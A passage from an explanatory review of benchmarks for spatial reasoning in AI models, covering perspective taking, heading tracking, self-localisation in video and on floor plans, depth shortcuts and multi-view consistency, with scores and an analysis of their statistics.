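| Always answers from the camera | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Takes the person's viewpoint on a third of the questions and guesses the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always guesses | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A model that always answers from the camera's viewpoint scores twice the chance level without any perspective taking. It gets the same total as a model that sometimes succeeds at the real task, so only their separate scores distinguish them.

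Real models behave like the top row. Leonard and Murray (2026), in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, tested LLaVA-1.5-13B on pictures of a figure facing different ways. It scored 100% on aligned questions, 0% on unaligned ones and 50% overall. On Isle Bricks V2, a set of toy-brick scenes, it scored 100% on aligned questions, 27% on unaligned ones and 52% overall, and every unaligned question it got right used a view from directly above. On ordinary photographs it scored 83% on aligned questions, 14% on unaligned ones and 31% overall. The toy-brick and photograph totals aren't directly comparable, because about a third of the toy-brick questions were aligned, compared with about a quarter of the photograph questions. With the toy-brick mix, the photograph total would have been about 38%, so the difference in mix explains roughly 7 of the 21 points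 between the totals. These sets are small, apparently between 20 and 50 questions each.

A tester should decide which group a question belongs in by working out the answer in both frames and comparing them, because the person's heading alone isn't enough. In the worked example, the chair is to the right of the person at the lamp for any heading between 14 and 194 degrees. With the camera facing east, a left-or-right question can therefore be aligned even if the person faces almost due south.

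Splitting the questions makes each group smaller, which increases the sampling error. For a true rate p and n independent questions, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. On 100 four-option questions, a guessing model has an expected score of 25% with a standard error of 4.3 points, so it will score between about 17 and 33% in 95% of tests. A score of 32% on the unaligned questions is compatible with guessing, but a score of 0% is not. Adding questions would not fix the combined score, because the model that always answers from the camera's viewpoint already scores about eight standard errors above chance on all 200.

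Questions about the same scene are not independent, so the uncertainty is usually larger than the formula gives. One remedy is the bootstrap, which redraws the test items at random many times, allowing repeats, and records how much the score varies. *Lost on Campus* uses it for its navigation tasks. Qwen3.5-27B succeeded on 9.36% of the 1,100 routes around buildings and 11.50% of the 400 around intersections, with 95% intervals of 7.64 to 11.09 and 8.50 to 14.75. The intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that intersections are easier. When a test has several questions about each room, the tester should redraw whole rooms instead of single questions.

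### What people score

A human baseline shows whether the questions are answerable. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, 30 volunteers each answered one question per task. On the hardest task for the models, counting the blocks of every colour in an object, people got 93.3% and the best model 7.2%. With only 30 answers, the 95% interval for people is about 79 to 98%, still far above any model. Averaged over all thirteen tasks, people got 70.0% and the best model 51.5%, so a model might match people on this benchmark without scoring 100%.

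If half the volunteers answer "left" to a question about reference frames and half answer "right", the question probably doesn't make its frame clear, and the tester should rewrite it before testing any model. The volunteers should also be native speakers of the test's language, because Tamil and English speakers can disagree about which side of a ball is its left without either being wrong.

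## Testing whether a model knows its own position and heading

A person walking through a building can keep track of their position and heading by adding up their steps and turns, which psychologists call path integration. They can also look around and match what they see to a map. Testers have given AI models both problems, in text and in images. In the text tests, the model reads a list of moves and turns and has to say where it ends up or what it would see, while in the image tests it has to identify the moves and landmarks itself. The best score on lists of up to 200 moves is now 99%, but the best score for working out a camera's heading on a floor plan is about what lucky guessing would give.

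In *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025) introduced SPACE, an early benchmark built from cognitive science tasks, including mapping large environments, reasoning about layouts and spatial memory. They presented many of the tasks in separate text and image versions, which allowed a direct comparison between the two formats. They answered the title's question "Not yet". Most later benchmarks use only text or only images, so comparing the formats now means comparing different tasks.

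### Following moves and turns in text

Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial* (October 2025) has 330 problems about three particles on a 20 by 20 board. Each problem lists 10, 20, 50, 100 or 200 actions. An action moves a particle or the whole board one step forward, backward, left or right, or turns it by a multiple of 90 degrees. A particle that crosses the edge of the board reappears on the opposite side, and when the board moves or turns, the particles go with it. The model must then give a particle's position or heading, either on the board's fixed axes or relative to another particle. These problems have no observer, but tracking a particle's position and heading takes the same updates as tracking one's own.

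The published sample uses a smaller board with two particles. P1 faces south and takes one step backward, the board turns 180 degrees, and the model is asked which way P1 now faces. Stepping backward moves P1 north but leaves it facing south, and turning the board then makes it face north. A model will answer "south" if it makes only one of two mistakes, treating the backward step as a turn or forgetting that particles turn with the board, but it will answer correctly if it makes both.

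The same sample shows how relative questions differ from absolute ones. P1 starts at (1.5, 2.5) and P2 at (4.5, 2.5) on a 5 by 5 board. If y runs north and the board turns about its centre, P1 ends at (3.5, 1.5) and P2 at (0.5, 2.5). From P1, which now faces north, P2 is 1 ahead and 3 to the left. P2 was in the same relative position before the board turned, because the board carries both particles with it. Moving or turning the board never changes a relative answer, so a solver could ignore those actions. Models still did worse on the relative questions than on the absolute ones. A solver that doesn't ignore the board's movements has to track two poses instead of one, then convert one particle's position into the other's frame.

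Grok 4 Fast had the top score, 84.85%, until GPT-5.4 reached 99%, or about three errors in 330 problems. Snorkel AI has since archived the benchmark. Of the 33 models, 19 scored between 11.8% and 15.5%. With 330 problems, the standard error at that level is about 2 points, so the order of those 19 means almost nothing. Long written reasoning seems to account for much of the difference between models. OpenAI's gpt-5, which reasons before it answers, scored 73.94%, while gpt-5-chat, a conversational version that mostly doesn't, scored 14.85%.

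Small differences in reliability matter a lot over long lists. Suppose the five list lengths were equally common and every action had the same small chance of causing an error that was never corrected. A model that made one error in about 430 actions would score 85%, and one that made one error in about 7,500 would score 99%. Real errors are probably less regular, but the calculation gives a sense of how reliably GPT-5.4 has to track its actions.

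*Grid Spatial Understanding* shows what the slips look like in an older model, GPT-4o. Its navigation tasks come in two versions. In one, "right" and "forward" are fixed directions on the grid. In the other, they depend on which way the walker is facing, which changes with each turn. For a walker who starts at (0, 0) facing north, "go right 2, then forward 1" leads to (2, 1) in the fixed version. In the turning version, the walker turns east, moves two squares, and then continues east to (3, 0). GPT-4o reached the correct square on 71% of the two-dimensional routes in the turning version. When it had to write the directions for a given route, it got 89% right in the fixed version and 67% right in the turning version. Larger models often worked out the new heading after a turn but then took the next step as if they had never turned. On one long route, GPT-4o turned right while facing west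 and concluded that it faced east instead of north, although it got such turns right on shorter routes. "Right" always means east in the fixed version, so the model had switched back to fixed directions partway through the route.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 100% on every navigation task. It also solved harder versions with very long routes and turns that weren't multiples of 90 degrees.

### Turning on the spot

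*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tests rotation alone. In its benchmark, VRUBench, the observer stays in one place and turns two to five times, and the text describes what they see after every turn but the last. Suppose someone sees a lamp, turns left 90 degrees and sees a plant, turns right 180 degrees and sees a clock, and then turns left 90 degrees. They are facing their original direction again, so they see the lamp. If the last turn had been 90 degrees to the right, they would be facing a direction they had never looked in, and the correct answer would be "unknown".

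The benchmark has 19,591 of these items, and people score 100%. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 70% when it had to answer at once and 97% when it could reason first. The table shows percent accuracy by number of turns. Its top row is an estimate of what a model would score by always answering "unknown", assuming that all turn sizes from 0 to 360 degrees, in steps of 90, are equally likely.

| | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns | 5 turns | All |
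|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unknown" (estimate) | 48 | 38 | 31 | 25 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.7 | 40.0 | 33.4 | 25.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, answering at once | 50.0 | 51.9 | 53.9 | 56.2 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 81.3 | 63.7 | 49.4 | 39.3 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, answering at once | 77.5 | 71.0 | 67.5 | 64.4 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, reasoning first | 97.9 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
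| Gemini 3 Flash, answering at once | 84.2 | 77.2 | 73.2 | 69.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning first | 93.2 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 76.7 | 86.3 |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B's scores stay within a few points of the "unknown" row, so it may have answered "unknown" nearly every time. If so, its 37.6% is not evidence that it can track a heading.

Qwen3-32B does worse with reasoning than without it on items with four and five turns. Yang and colleagues limited reasoning to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the model may have reached the limit before finishing the longer items. Qwen3-VL-32B stayed near 96% under the same limit, so at least one model could do the task within it.

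Yang and colleagues conclude that training on images helps models with this task even when they receive only text. Most of their comparisons support that, but in one pair of large models, the text-only Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.8% and its vision-language counterpart scored 59.8%. *Grid Spatial Understanding* made similar comparisons on its text grids and found no clear pattern, so it is uncertain whether visual training helps with text problems. Probes could read each turn's direction and angle from the models' internal activations much more reliably than the resulting heading, which may help explain the errors.

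### When the text is less tidy

Lists of exact moves are an easy kind of text because somebody has already turned the scene into numbers. *SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, 2026) uses descriptions people wrote of photographs of real rooms. Some descriptions use compass directions. Others place things relative to an observer or to the way a piece of furniture faces. Jiang and colleagues call these egocentric, although the furniture ones are entity-centred. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model they tested, answered 88.74% of the questions correctly with compass descriptions and 58.70% with the others.

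Those totals mix different kinds of question in different proportions, so a fairer comparison uses only the questions about how objects lie relative to one another. The model scored 89% on the 56 of these with compass descriptions and 43% on the 28 with the other descriptions. With so few questions, the second figure could easily be off by 18 points either way, but the gap would still be large.

Jiang and colleagues give the example of a person lying on their back with their head to the north. The person's left is to the east, as if they had been standing facing south and fallen backwards. Models tended to answer west. West is on the left for somebody facing north, and on most maps, and Jiang and colleagues think the models were repeating a common association between "left" and "west" instead of working out the person's heading. Most of the models they tested were small, with 7 to 14 billion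 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so this is weaker evidence about the largest models.

Knowing one's pose is also different from knowing where to go next. *Limits of Spatial Reasoning Using LLMs* (Ithivatana and Bennett, 2026) tests both in a simulated grid warehouse. In the execution tasks, GPT-5-mini followed a list of moves and reported its final direction relative to a target object. In the planning tasks, it had to find the shortest route itself, sometimes while carrying objects or pushing pallets in a set order. Accuracy was high on short and moderately long lists and lower on long ones, but it dropped much more sharply on planning. Stronger models, including ChatGPT-5.2 with extended thinking, still had difficulty pushing objects in order.

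Planning a route adds to the tracking a model must do, because it has to work out its position and heading after every move it considers, including those it rejects. It also has to search through alternatives. A model that fails to find the shortest route may therefore still track its position and heading correctly, so testers who want to measure self-localisation should ask for them directly.

Ithivatana and Bennett also found that models did better when the problem named coloured walls than when it used compass directions. Both are world-centred, since both stay fixed when the observer turns. Perhaps compass words lead models to treat east as "right", whereas a red wall has no such association.

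### Finding the observer's pose in video

Video requires the model to infer movements from the footage. For *SAW-Bench*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) recorded 786 videos with camera glasses in 15 main indoor and outdoor settings, plus some extra locations. The wearers followed planned routes, so the correct answers were known in advance. The benchmark has 2,071 multiple-choice questions in six tasks, all about the wearer. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the best model differs from row to row.

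| Task | What the model has to work out | People | Best model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-localisation | Where in the space the observer is, such as a corner, a side or the centre | 94.0 | 53.0 | 34.0 |
| Relative direction | How the starting and ending viewpoints lie relative to each other | 89.4 | 41.1 | 25.9 |
| Route shape | What shape the observer's path made | 97.6 | 66.1 | 21.4 |
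| Reverse route plan | Which moves lead back to the start | 93.0 | 61.6 | 27.5 |
| Spatial memory | What changed in the scene between two clips | 88.5 | 66.0 | 28.0 |
| Spatial affordance | Whether an action is physically possible from there | 79.0 | 71.0 | 56.2 |
| All questions | | 91.6 | 53.9 | 27.5 |

The human scores come from two graduate students who had no time limit. Gemini 3 Flash had the best overall score, but Qwen2.5-VL-32B had the best score on self-localisation, 53.0%. Luck has probably raised that score a little, because it is the highest of 23 models' scores and the task has about 200 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points. Always choosing the most common answer scores 38%.

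The video helped some models very little. GPT-5.2 scored 45.5% on self-localisation with the video and 38.0% without it. On relative direction, it scored 25.8% with the video and 23.0% without. Li and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 caption each video and then answer from the caption alone. Its overall score was 31.34%, the same as without the video. A caption like "a person walks through a courtyard" leaves out the turns, which most of the questions depend on.

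The relative-direction questions require path integration. If somebody walks 4 m north, turns right and walks 3 m east, their starting point is now 3 m behind them and 4 m to their right. A model that missed the turn would place the start 7 m directly behind them. Accuracy on these questions depends heavily on the number of turns. Gemini 3 Flash scored 73% on straight paths, 71% with one turn and 41% with two, while people scored 100%, 97% and 90%. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 90% on straight paths but only 9% with one turn, far below chance. This suggests that it tends to give one answer that happens to be right for straight paths, so its 90% is probably weak evidence that it can track movement. The straight and single-turn groups are small, apparently 30 and 58 questions.

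#### Head turns and body movements

The clearest error in SAW-Bench is mistaking head turns for changes in walking direction. Some of the people recording walked in a straight line with their head still, some walked the same line while often turning their head left and right, and some walked a real zigzag. Gemini 3 Flash described the straight walk with head turns as a zigzag 60.0% of the time, and Qwen3-VL-235B did so 53.3% of the time. Their written explanations mentioned the camera's rotations but treated them as changes in the direction of walking.

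A video contains the information needed to avoid this mistake. When a camera turns by 10 degrees without moving, everything in view shifts by 10 degrees, however far away it is. When a camera moves half a metre sideways, an object 1 m ahead shifts by about 27 degrees and an object 10 m ahead by about 3. A model that detects only that the scene has shifted left, and not whether near and far objects shifted by the same amount, can't tell a turn from a sideways step and will confuse changes in the observer's heading with changes in position.

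The open models also tended to rely on a few frames. When asked for the route back to the starting point in one video, Qwen3-VL-235B compared only the beginning and end of the video. Gemini 3 Flash listed the moves and reversed them, which gave the correct route. On the spatial-memory questions, several models concluded that an object had not existed earlier because the camera hadn't shown it then.

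### Placing a view on a plan

*GST-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can find a camera's position and heading by matching a view to a map. The model watches a video that explores a simulated home or other indoor scene. It then gets a plan of the scene from above, which shows the outlines of walls and furniture but not their appearance, and a new picture taken from a spot the video's camera never visited. It has to mark where the new picture was taken and give the direction the camera was facing. Human checkers removed items in which the new view overlapped too little with the video for a person to place it.

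Answers can earn partial credit. Each heading is checked against limits of 15, 30 and 45 degrees from the correct one, and its score is the percentage of limits it meets. A heading that is 20 degrees off meets two of the three and scores 67 out of 100. Positions are scored the same way, with five limits between 100 and 300 pixels on the plan.

People scored 84 on position and 85 on heading, though they answered only 20 items per task. The best model on position, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 37.47, compared with 16.51 for random guessing. The best on heading, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 21.52, compared with 15.55 for random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over guessing may be luck. The scores imply about 220 heading questions, so a guesser's score would vary by about 2 points between tests, and the luckiest of 22 guessing models would probably score about 21.

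A model can get some credit for position by recognising the room, since any point near the middle of the correct room may be close enough. To work out the heading, it has to match particular things in the picture to their outlines on the plan. If the model knew where the camera stood, one identified landmark would be enough, as with the restaurant and the station exit in the Taiwan example. Heading scores are close to guessing, which suggests that the models do not reliably make even one such match.

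Zhang and colleagues also tried to find out whether the models fail to see or fail to combine what they have seen, using related object-finding tasks rather than self-localisation. In the standard version, the model has to give the direction from a new viewpoint to an object, such as an armchair, that appeared in the video but isn't visible now. The control removes the video and replaces the picture from the new viewpoint with one that shows the armchair. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 22.11 in the standard version to 61.20 in the control, GPT-5's from 31.09 to 65.61, and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 12.50 to 13.40. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the commercial models see well enough but can't combine information across frames, whereas the open ones fail at both.

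That conclusion may be too strong for direction, because a visible object must be in front of the camera. If the camera takes in about 90 degrees and the objects are spread evenly across the picture, always answering "straight ahead" would score about 67, slightly more than either commercial model got. Distance has no such shortcut, and Gemini 3 Pro's distance score also rose, from 27.39 to 55.79, while GPT-5's rose by less than 4 points. The evidence that the models fail to combine frames is therefore fairly good for Gemini 3 Pro and weaker for GPT-5.

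### Orientation in a simulated city

Unlike the benchmarks above, *UrbanGround* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets the model control the camera. The model can walk, look around and open a map in a simulation of Hong Kong built from the city's official three-dimensional maps. In the orientation task, it must work out directions and relative positions from its current heading and choose one of four answers. A separate recognition task tests only whether the model can identify what is there. This gives a rough check on whether orientation errors come from failures of recognition, though the two tasks use different questions.

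All twelve models did well on recognition, scoring 75.0% to 93.8%. Their orientation scores ranged from 23.3% to 58.3%, and guessing would give 25%. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash tied for the highest orientation score, but there seem to be only 60 orientation questions, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 46% to 71%. Human testers completed all 810 of the benchmark's tasks under the same step limit, which shows that the tasks are possible, but it isn't a percentage comparable to the models' scores.

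Newer models did much better on orientation. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 23.3% on orientation and 82.5% on recognition, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 58.3% and 92.5%. These are the most recent models in any of the picture tests here. SAW-Bench and GST-Bench tested older models, so current models may do better on those too.

Ju and colleagues also tested navigation. Models succeeded on 15.0% to 81.3% of short trips to a visible destination, but on 0% to 5.0% of trips across several streets. On these long trips, the map marks the model's position, but the model still has to work out its heading by lining up the map with the street.

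GPT-5.5 didn't complete any of the long trips. In 98.8% of them it got closer to the destination at some point, but only 57.5% ended closer than they began. On average, 67% of the original distance remained at its closest point and 99% at the end. Losing its heading would explain why it walked back the way it came, but hedges, barriers and footbridges would also explain some of it. In one example, the model kept walking into an obstacle in the middle of a road. The navigation scores are therefore much weaker evidence about self-localisation than the orientation scores.

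### Where on the list the failure lies

An answer can go wrong at five points: seeing the objects, picking the frame, holding the layout, transforming it and using the result. When the exact moves are given in text, the model doesn't need to see anything, and it can easily hold the layout by rereading the list and writing down its pose after every step. The remaining work is mostly transformation, which the strongest models now do almost perfectly. They can add up 200 moves and turns, so they should easily handle a path with two turns in a video once they know what the turns were.

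The trouble in video therefore probably comes earlier, when the model has to extract the camera's movement and heading from the frames and remember them. Models score high on object recognition in *UrbanGround*, so recognition is not the main obstacle. In SAW-Bench they confuse head turns with walking, which suggests that they have trouble tracking movement. A model can identify every tree and bench in a video and still misjudge how the camera moved past them.

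It is harder to separate a model's memory of the layout from its ability to see the turns. Most models in SAW-Bench received two frames per second, and none received a list of poses. A model that misread one turn in three would do badly on paths with two turns even with a perfect memory, and so would a model that read every turn correctly but forgot the first one. To tell these failures apart, a tester could ask the model to write down each turn as it watches, check that list against the real route, and then give the model the correct list and repeat the question.

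This account fits the strongest models best. Smaller models also fail at transformation, as in the *SpatialText* descriptions. A model can also handle turns but fail when it has to use positions. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 97% with reasoning on VRUBench, which requires only adding angles. But a thinking version of the model got barely half of the direction questions right in the test by Sun, Xiao and colleagues. Those questions involve positions as well as headings, and the test supplied the objects' true positions.

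Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on similar questions about other scenes. Its heading score rose from 17.64 to 44.39, twice that of the best untrained model, and its position score rose from 24.81 to 40.55. A small model could therefore learn to use much more of the information available in the same kind of video and plan. People still scored about twice as high as the trained model on both measures.

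## Testing judgements from the model's own viewpoint

A model does not need to work out its own pose to answer a question such as "Is the mug to the left of the laptop, as the camera sees them?", because the camera supplies the origin and axes. Such egocentric questions have a reputation for being easy, and the best model in COMFORT did well only on them. How easy they are depends on how much of the answer a model can read directly from the image.

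### Position in the picture and position in space

Each object in a picture has a column and a row. For a level camera, the column depends on the object's distance to the right divided by its distance ahead. How far a point on the floor appears below the horizon depends on the camera's height divided by the point's distance ahead.

Suppose the units in the worked example are metres and the camera is 1.5 m above the floor. The lamp is 3 m ahead and 2 m to the left, so its base appears in the image at column −0.67, in a row 0.5 below the horizon. The chair is 2 m ahead and 2 m to the right, so it appears at column 1, in a row 0.75 below the horizon. The chair is therefore lower and further right than the lamp in the image, and it is also nearer and further right in the scene. A model could tell which object is nearer and which is further right by comparing rows and columns, without working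 out any distance.

Comparing rows fails when the objects don't stand on the same floor. A lamp hanging 1 m ahead, above camera height, appears higher in the picture than the chair, although it is nearer. Comparing columns can mislead too. A plant 6 m ahead and 3 m to the right has a column of 0.5, so it appears to the left of the chair even though it is 1 m further to the right. A tester should not ask "Which is further right?" about that pair, because both answers are defensible.

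### Left and right in one picture

Early VLMs had trouble even with left and right. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, photographed the same objects in different arrangements and found that all 18 models they tested did poorly. One model that nearly matched people on a general test of questions about images scored 56% on theirs.

*Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* (Khemlani, Tran and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that can answer a question correctly still does so when the question is reworded. Its benchmark, TableTest, has 4,032 computer-generated images of two objects side by side on a table, and eight ways of asking which is on the left. The paper also tests models with sentences in place of the images, such as "The blender is on the left side of the table." The table shows accuracy in percent for two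 of the three models on five of the eight prompts.

| Prompt | Llama 3.2, image | Llama 3.2, text | Idefics2, image | Idefics2, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this statement true or false? | 86 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Choose a true statement from four | 86 | 93 | 84 | 95 |
| Choose a false statement from four | 44 | 85 | 43 | 86 |
| Is A to the left or to the right of B? | 98 | 98 | 85 | 100 |
| Name both objects in "The ... is to the left of the ..." | 26 | 96 | 39 | 88 |

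Llama 3.2 almost always answered the direct question correctly, so it could usually tell which object was on the left. It could also fill in both names when given a description of the scene in words. It failed to do this from an image, although it recognised at least 96% of the objects when they appeared alone. Two of the four statements in each list are false, so guessing would give 50% on the third prompt. Both models scored lower than that with images, probably because they often picked a true statement, as if the question had no "not".

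These models are old and small (8 to 11 billion parameters), and current ones may be less sensitive to wording, but left and right still cause some errors. In *SpatialChain* (2026), which selected complex test questions, Claude 4.6 scored 76% on 314 "left of" questions and 83% on 327 "right of" questions.

A model can answer every TableTest question by finding two objects and comparing their columns. A high score shows that the model can match names to places in the picture and understand the wording, but it is not evidence that the model represents the table as a surface with depth.

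### Front and behind

In most photographs, the farther of two objects also appears higher in the picture. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, sorted the questions in two benchmarks that ask which object is closer or farther by whether they fit this pattern. Excluding pairs at nearly the same height in the picture, they found that the rule "higher means farther" correctly answers 88% of these questions in EmbSpatial-Bench, a test designed with robots in mind, and 85% in CV-Bench. A model could therefore score well on these questions in either benchmark without estimating depth.

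Accuracy drops on questions that break the rule. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 73.3% on the EmbSpatial-Bench questions that fit the rule and 41.7% on those that break it. The drop was much smaller on CV-Bench, from 98.1% to 90.8%, but only 65 CV-Bench questions break the rule.

Photographs that break the rule may also be harder for other reasons, such as clutter. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, controlled for this by rendering scenes in which they could move an object up or down the picture without changing which object was closer. When height and size in the picture both agreed with the true depth, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 94.4%. When height pointed to the wrong object, it scored 42.8%, and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B scored 7.4%. Guessing would score about 50%, so LLaVA-OneVision's 7.4% means it followed the misleading cue nearly every time. The effect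 was weaker in real photographs, where Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 89.2% to 75.0%.

#### The newest models

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.7, on rendered scenes of coloured blocks, spheres, cylinders and cones. The models judged whether statements about five relations were true. For each relation, Dan chose a measurement in the picture that could serve as a shortcut, and balanced the statements so that the shortcut gave the right answer exactly half the time.

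One scene tests whether a pink cube fits between a cylinder and a sphere. In the picture, the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap is only 60, because the cube is nearer the camera. On the ground, the gap is 1.85 units wide and the cube is 1.12, so it fits. Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it doesn't. The question is not strictly egocentric, because the answer is the same for every observer, but it requires the same depth information as an egocentric question.

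On the medium-difficulty scenes, the four models scored 93 to 96% where the shortcut worked and 60 to 75% where it failed. Two relations, "between" and "touching", exaggerate this gap because their misleading cases are also the borderline or hidden ones. Without these two relations, the gap is 12 points for Opus 5.5 and 21 to 27 for the others. Dan set reasoning effort to low for every model except Grok 4.7, which ran at its default setting. At high effort, GPT-5.5's accuracy on the misleading "fits" statements rose from 33% to 57%, which is still poor for a true-or-false question.

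When Dan replaced the picture with ground coordinates and exact definitions of the relations, these three models scored 99 to 100%. Their errors therefore came from working out the layout from the picture, not from reasoning about the layout. Similarly, in the self-localisation tests, models tracked moves given in text much better than camera movements in video.

CueClash can't show whether models judge "closer" by depth, because the lower object is the nearer one in all 480 of its "closer" statements. Dan's check on CV-Bench photographs includes pairs where the lower object is farther, and Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 10 to 22 points lower on them. A high score on ordinary photographs is therefore weak evidence that a model uses depth, unless the tester also reports the score on such pairs separately.

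### Objects that never appear together

Comparing the columns in which two objects appear only works within one picture. Suppose a person wearing a camera films a sofa at the left edge of one frame, then turns round and films a window at the right edge of another. To work out where the sofa is relative to the window, a model has to know how the camera moved between the two frames.

Ravi, Sarch and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Context?*, tested such judgements with 5,399 questions about 1,668 simulated indoor scenes, using only pairs of objects that never share a frame. To compute the correct direction, they took the camera's axes from a frame that shows one object and worked out where the other lies along them. People scored 94.0%. The best of the seven models, GPT-4o, scored 65.6% when red circles marked the two objects and 62.9% when they didn't. Models' scores fell from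 about 60% to 30% as the gap between sightings of the two objects widened.

These scores come from a language model that rated each answer from 1 to 5 for its similarity to the reference answer, so partly correct answers earned credit and the scores are not percentages of correct answers. Some questions ask which of two objects is larger, and a model can guess that a vase is smaller than a couch without combining any frames. All the models did worst on questions about direction and about size and fit.

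Describing the camera's path in words raised GPT-4o's score to 67.6%, and a view of the scene from above raised it to 68.2%. Giving it the objects' true positions and volumes raised it to 83.2%. Ravi and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble building the layout from the video. That is probably right, but the volumes also give the answers to the size questions, so part of the gain is unrelated to combining frames.

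### Several cameras at once

A self-driving car has cameras facing in several directions, so it doesn't have to remember what was behind it, but it must combine pictures with different axes. For example, an object on the left of the rear camera's picture is on the car's right.

*Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (Gholami, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ego3D-Bench, a set of over 8,600 questions built from three driving datasets whose cars carry five to seven cameras. The team tested 16 vision-language models. People averaged 85.3% on the multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 37.5%. GPT-4o's scores on the eight question types average about 60%.

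Most of that lead over guessing doesn't come from the pictures. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro together averaged 58.8% with the pictures and 53.8% without them. Finding the objects doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either, at least for InternVL3-14B, which scored 51.7% normally and 51.8% when boxes marked the right objects. (Gholami and colleagues also propose a remedy, Ego3D-VLM, which gives the model a written map.)

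Ego3D-Bench separates ego-centred questions, about the car and an object, from object-centred ones, about two or more objects. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | People, ego-centred | People, object-centred | GPT-4o, ego-centred | GPT-4o, object-centred | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far away is it? | 78.2 | 57.1 | 51.4 | 38.4 | about 25 |
| Would a move bring the two closer together? | 100 | 95.3 | 86.9 | 71.1 | about 50 |
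| Which of two objects is closer? | 85.0 | 94.1 | 65.9 | 84.2 | about 50 |
| Where is one object as seen from another? | – | 100 | – | 47.7 | about 24 |

Ego-centred questions are easier for both people and GPT-4o in two of the three tasks that have both kinds. The third task asks which of two objects is closer, and there the ego-centred questions are harder for both, so the questions probably differ in difficulty. Not all of the object-centred questions are entity-centred. The distance between a van and a bus, for example, is the same from every viewpoint. Only the last row asks for a position from another object's viewpoint, and it has the widest gap between people and GPT-4o, about 52 points.

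A model can answer some ego-centred questions without combining cameras. For example, it can estimate a pedestrian's distance from the one picture that shows them, because on a flat road the image row where the pedestrian stands gives a rough distance. Object-centred questions are a better test of whether a model can combine the cameras' pictures into one layout.

### Walking round the scene

If a model represents where things are, its answers from different viewpoints should be consistent with each other. *Diagnosing Spatial Consistency across Perspectives and Viewpoints in Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests this with SCOPE, which has about 20,100 questions on 939 scenes. Each scene has eight views, spaced 45 degrees apart around a circle, with the camera facing the centre. As the camera moves anticlockwise, a bench that was to the left of a bin appears behind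 it and then to its right.

Kim and colleagues tested 26 models. When asked for a direction from the camera's viewpoint in a single view, GPT-5-mini scored 89.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.9% and people 97.7%. These two models gave eight answers that all fitted one layout in only about half the scenes, compared with 87.5% for people. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models rely on shortcuts.

Much of this drop follows from the accuracy scores alone. If GPT-5-mini's errors fell at random, it would get all eight views right in about 41% of scenes (0.896 to the eighth power). The same calculation gives about 83% for people. Both did slightly better than that, so the consistency score adds little to the accuracy score. Even perfect consistency wouldn't prove that a model has a stable layout of the scene. If the objects stand on the same floor, a model can give eight matching answers by reading rows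 and columns correctly in each picture, without connecting the views.

Kim and colleagues found that models handle some directions much worse than others and fail to work out how directions change when the observer moves.

The uneven performance across directions fits the earlier results. Models generally told left from right better than front from behind, and did worse on diagonals such as "front-left", which require both distinctions. Weaker models almost never chose some of the eight directions, although SCOPE uses them all about equally often.

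To test updating, Kim and colleagues show the model one picture and ask it to imagine a point midway between two objects, such as a bicycle and a bin, and to "rotate 90° counter-clockwise around this point". The model then has to say where the bicycle is relative to the bin. No picture shows the new view, so the model can't get the answer directly from image coordinates. People scored 88.7%. GPT-5-mini scored highest among the models at 48.5%, and most models were close to the 25% expected from guessing.

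GPT-5-mini's most common error on 90- and 270-degree turns was to rotate the wrong way, and it made fewer errors on 180-degree turns. The wording may explain part of this, because it can be read as moving the observer or turning the objects. If the bicycle is to the left of the bin and the observer walks 90 degrees anticlockwise round them, the bicycle ends up behind the bin. If the objects turn anticlockwise instead, it ends up in front. After 180 degrees, both readings give "right". Most people chose the intended reading, so the question can be understood, but the wording "walk a quarter of the way round" would make it possible to tell a misreading from a failure to rotate the scene.

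SCOPE also gives models four views and asks which one fits a statement such as "the lamp post is to the front-left of the bench", judged from the camera's viewpoint. A model could judge each view separately, so the task doesn't require combining them. GPT-5-mini scored 83.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.9% on single views but exactly 25.0% here, which suggests that it kept choosing the same option.

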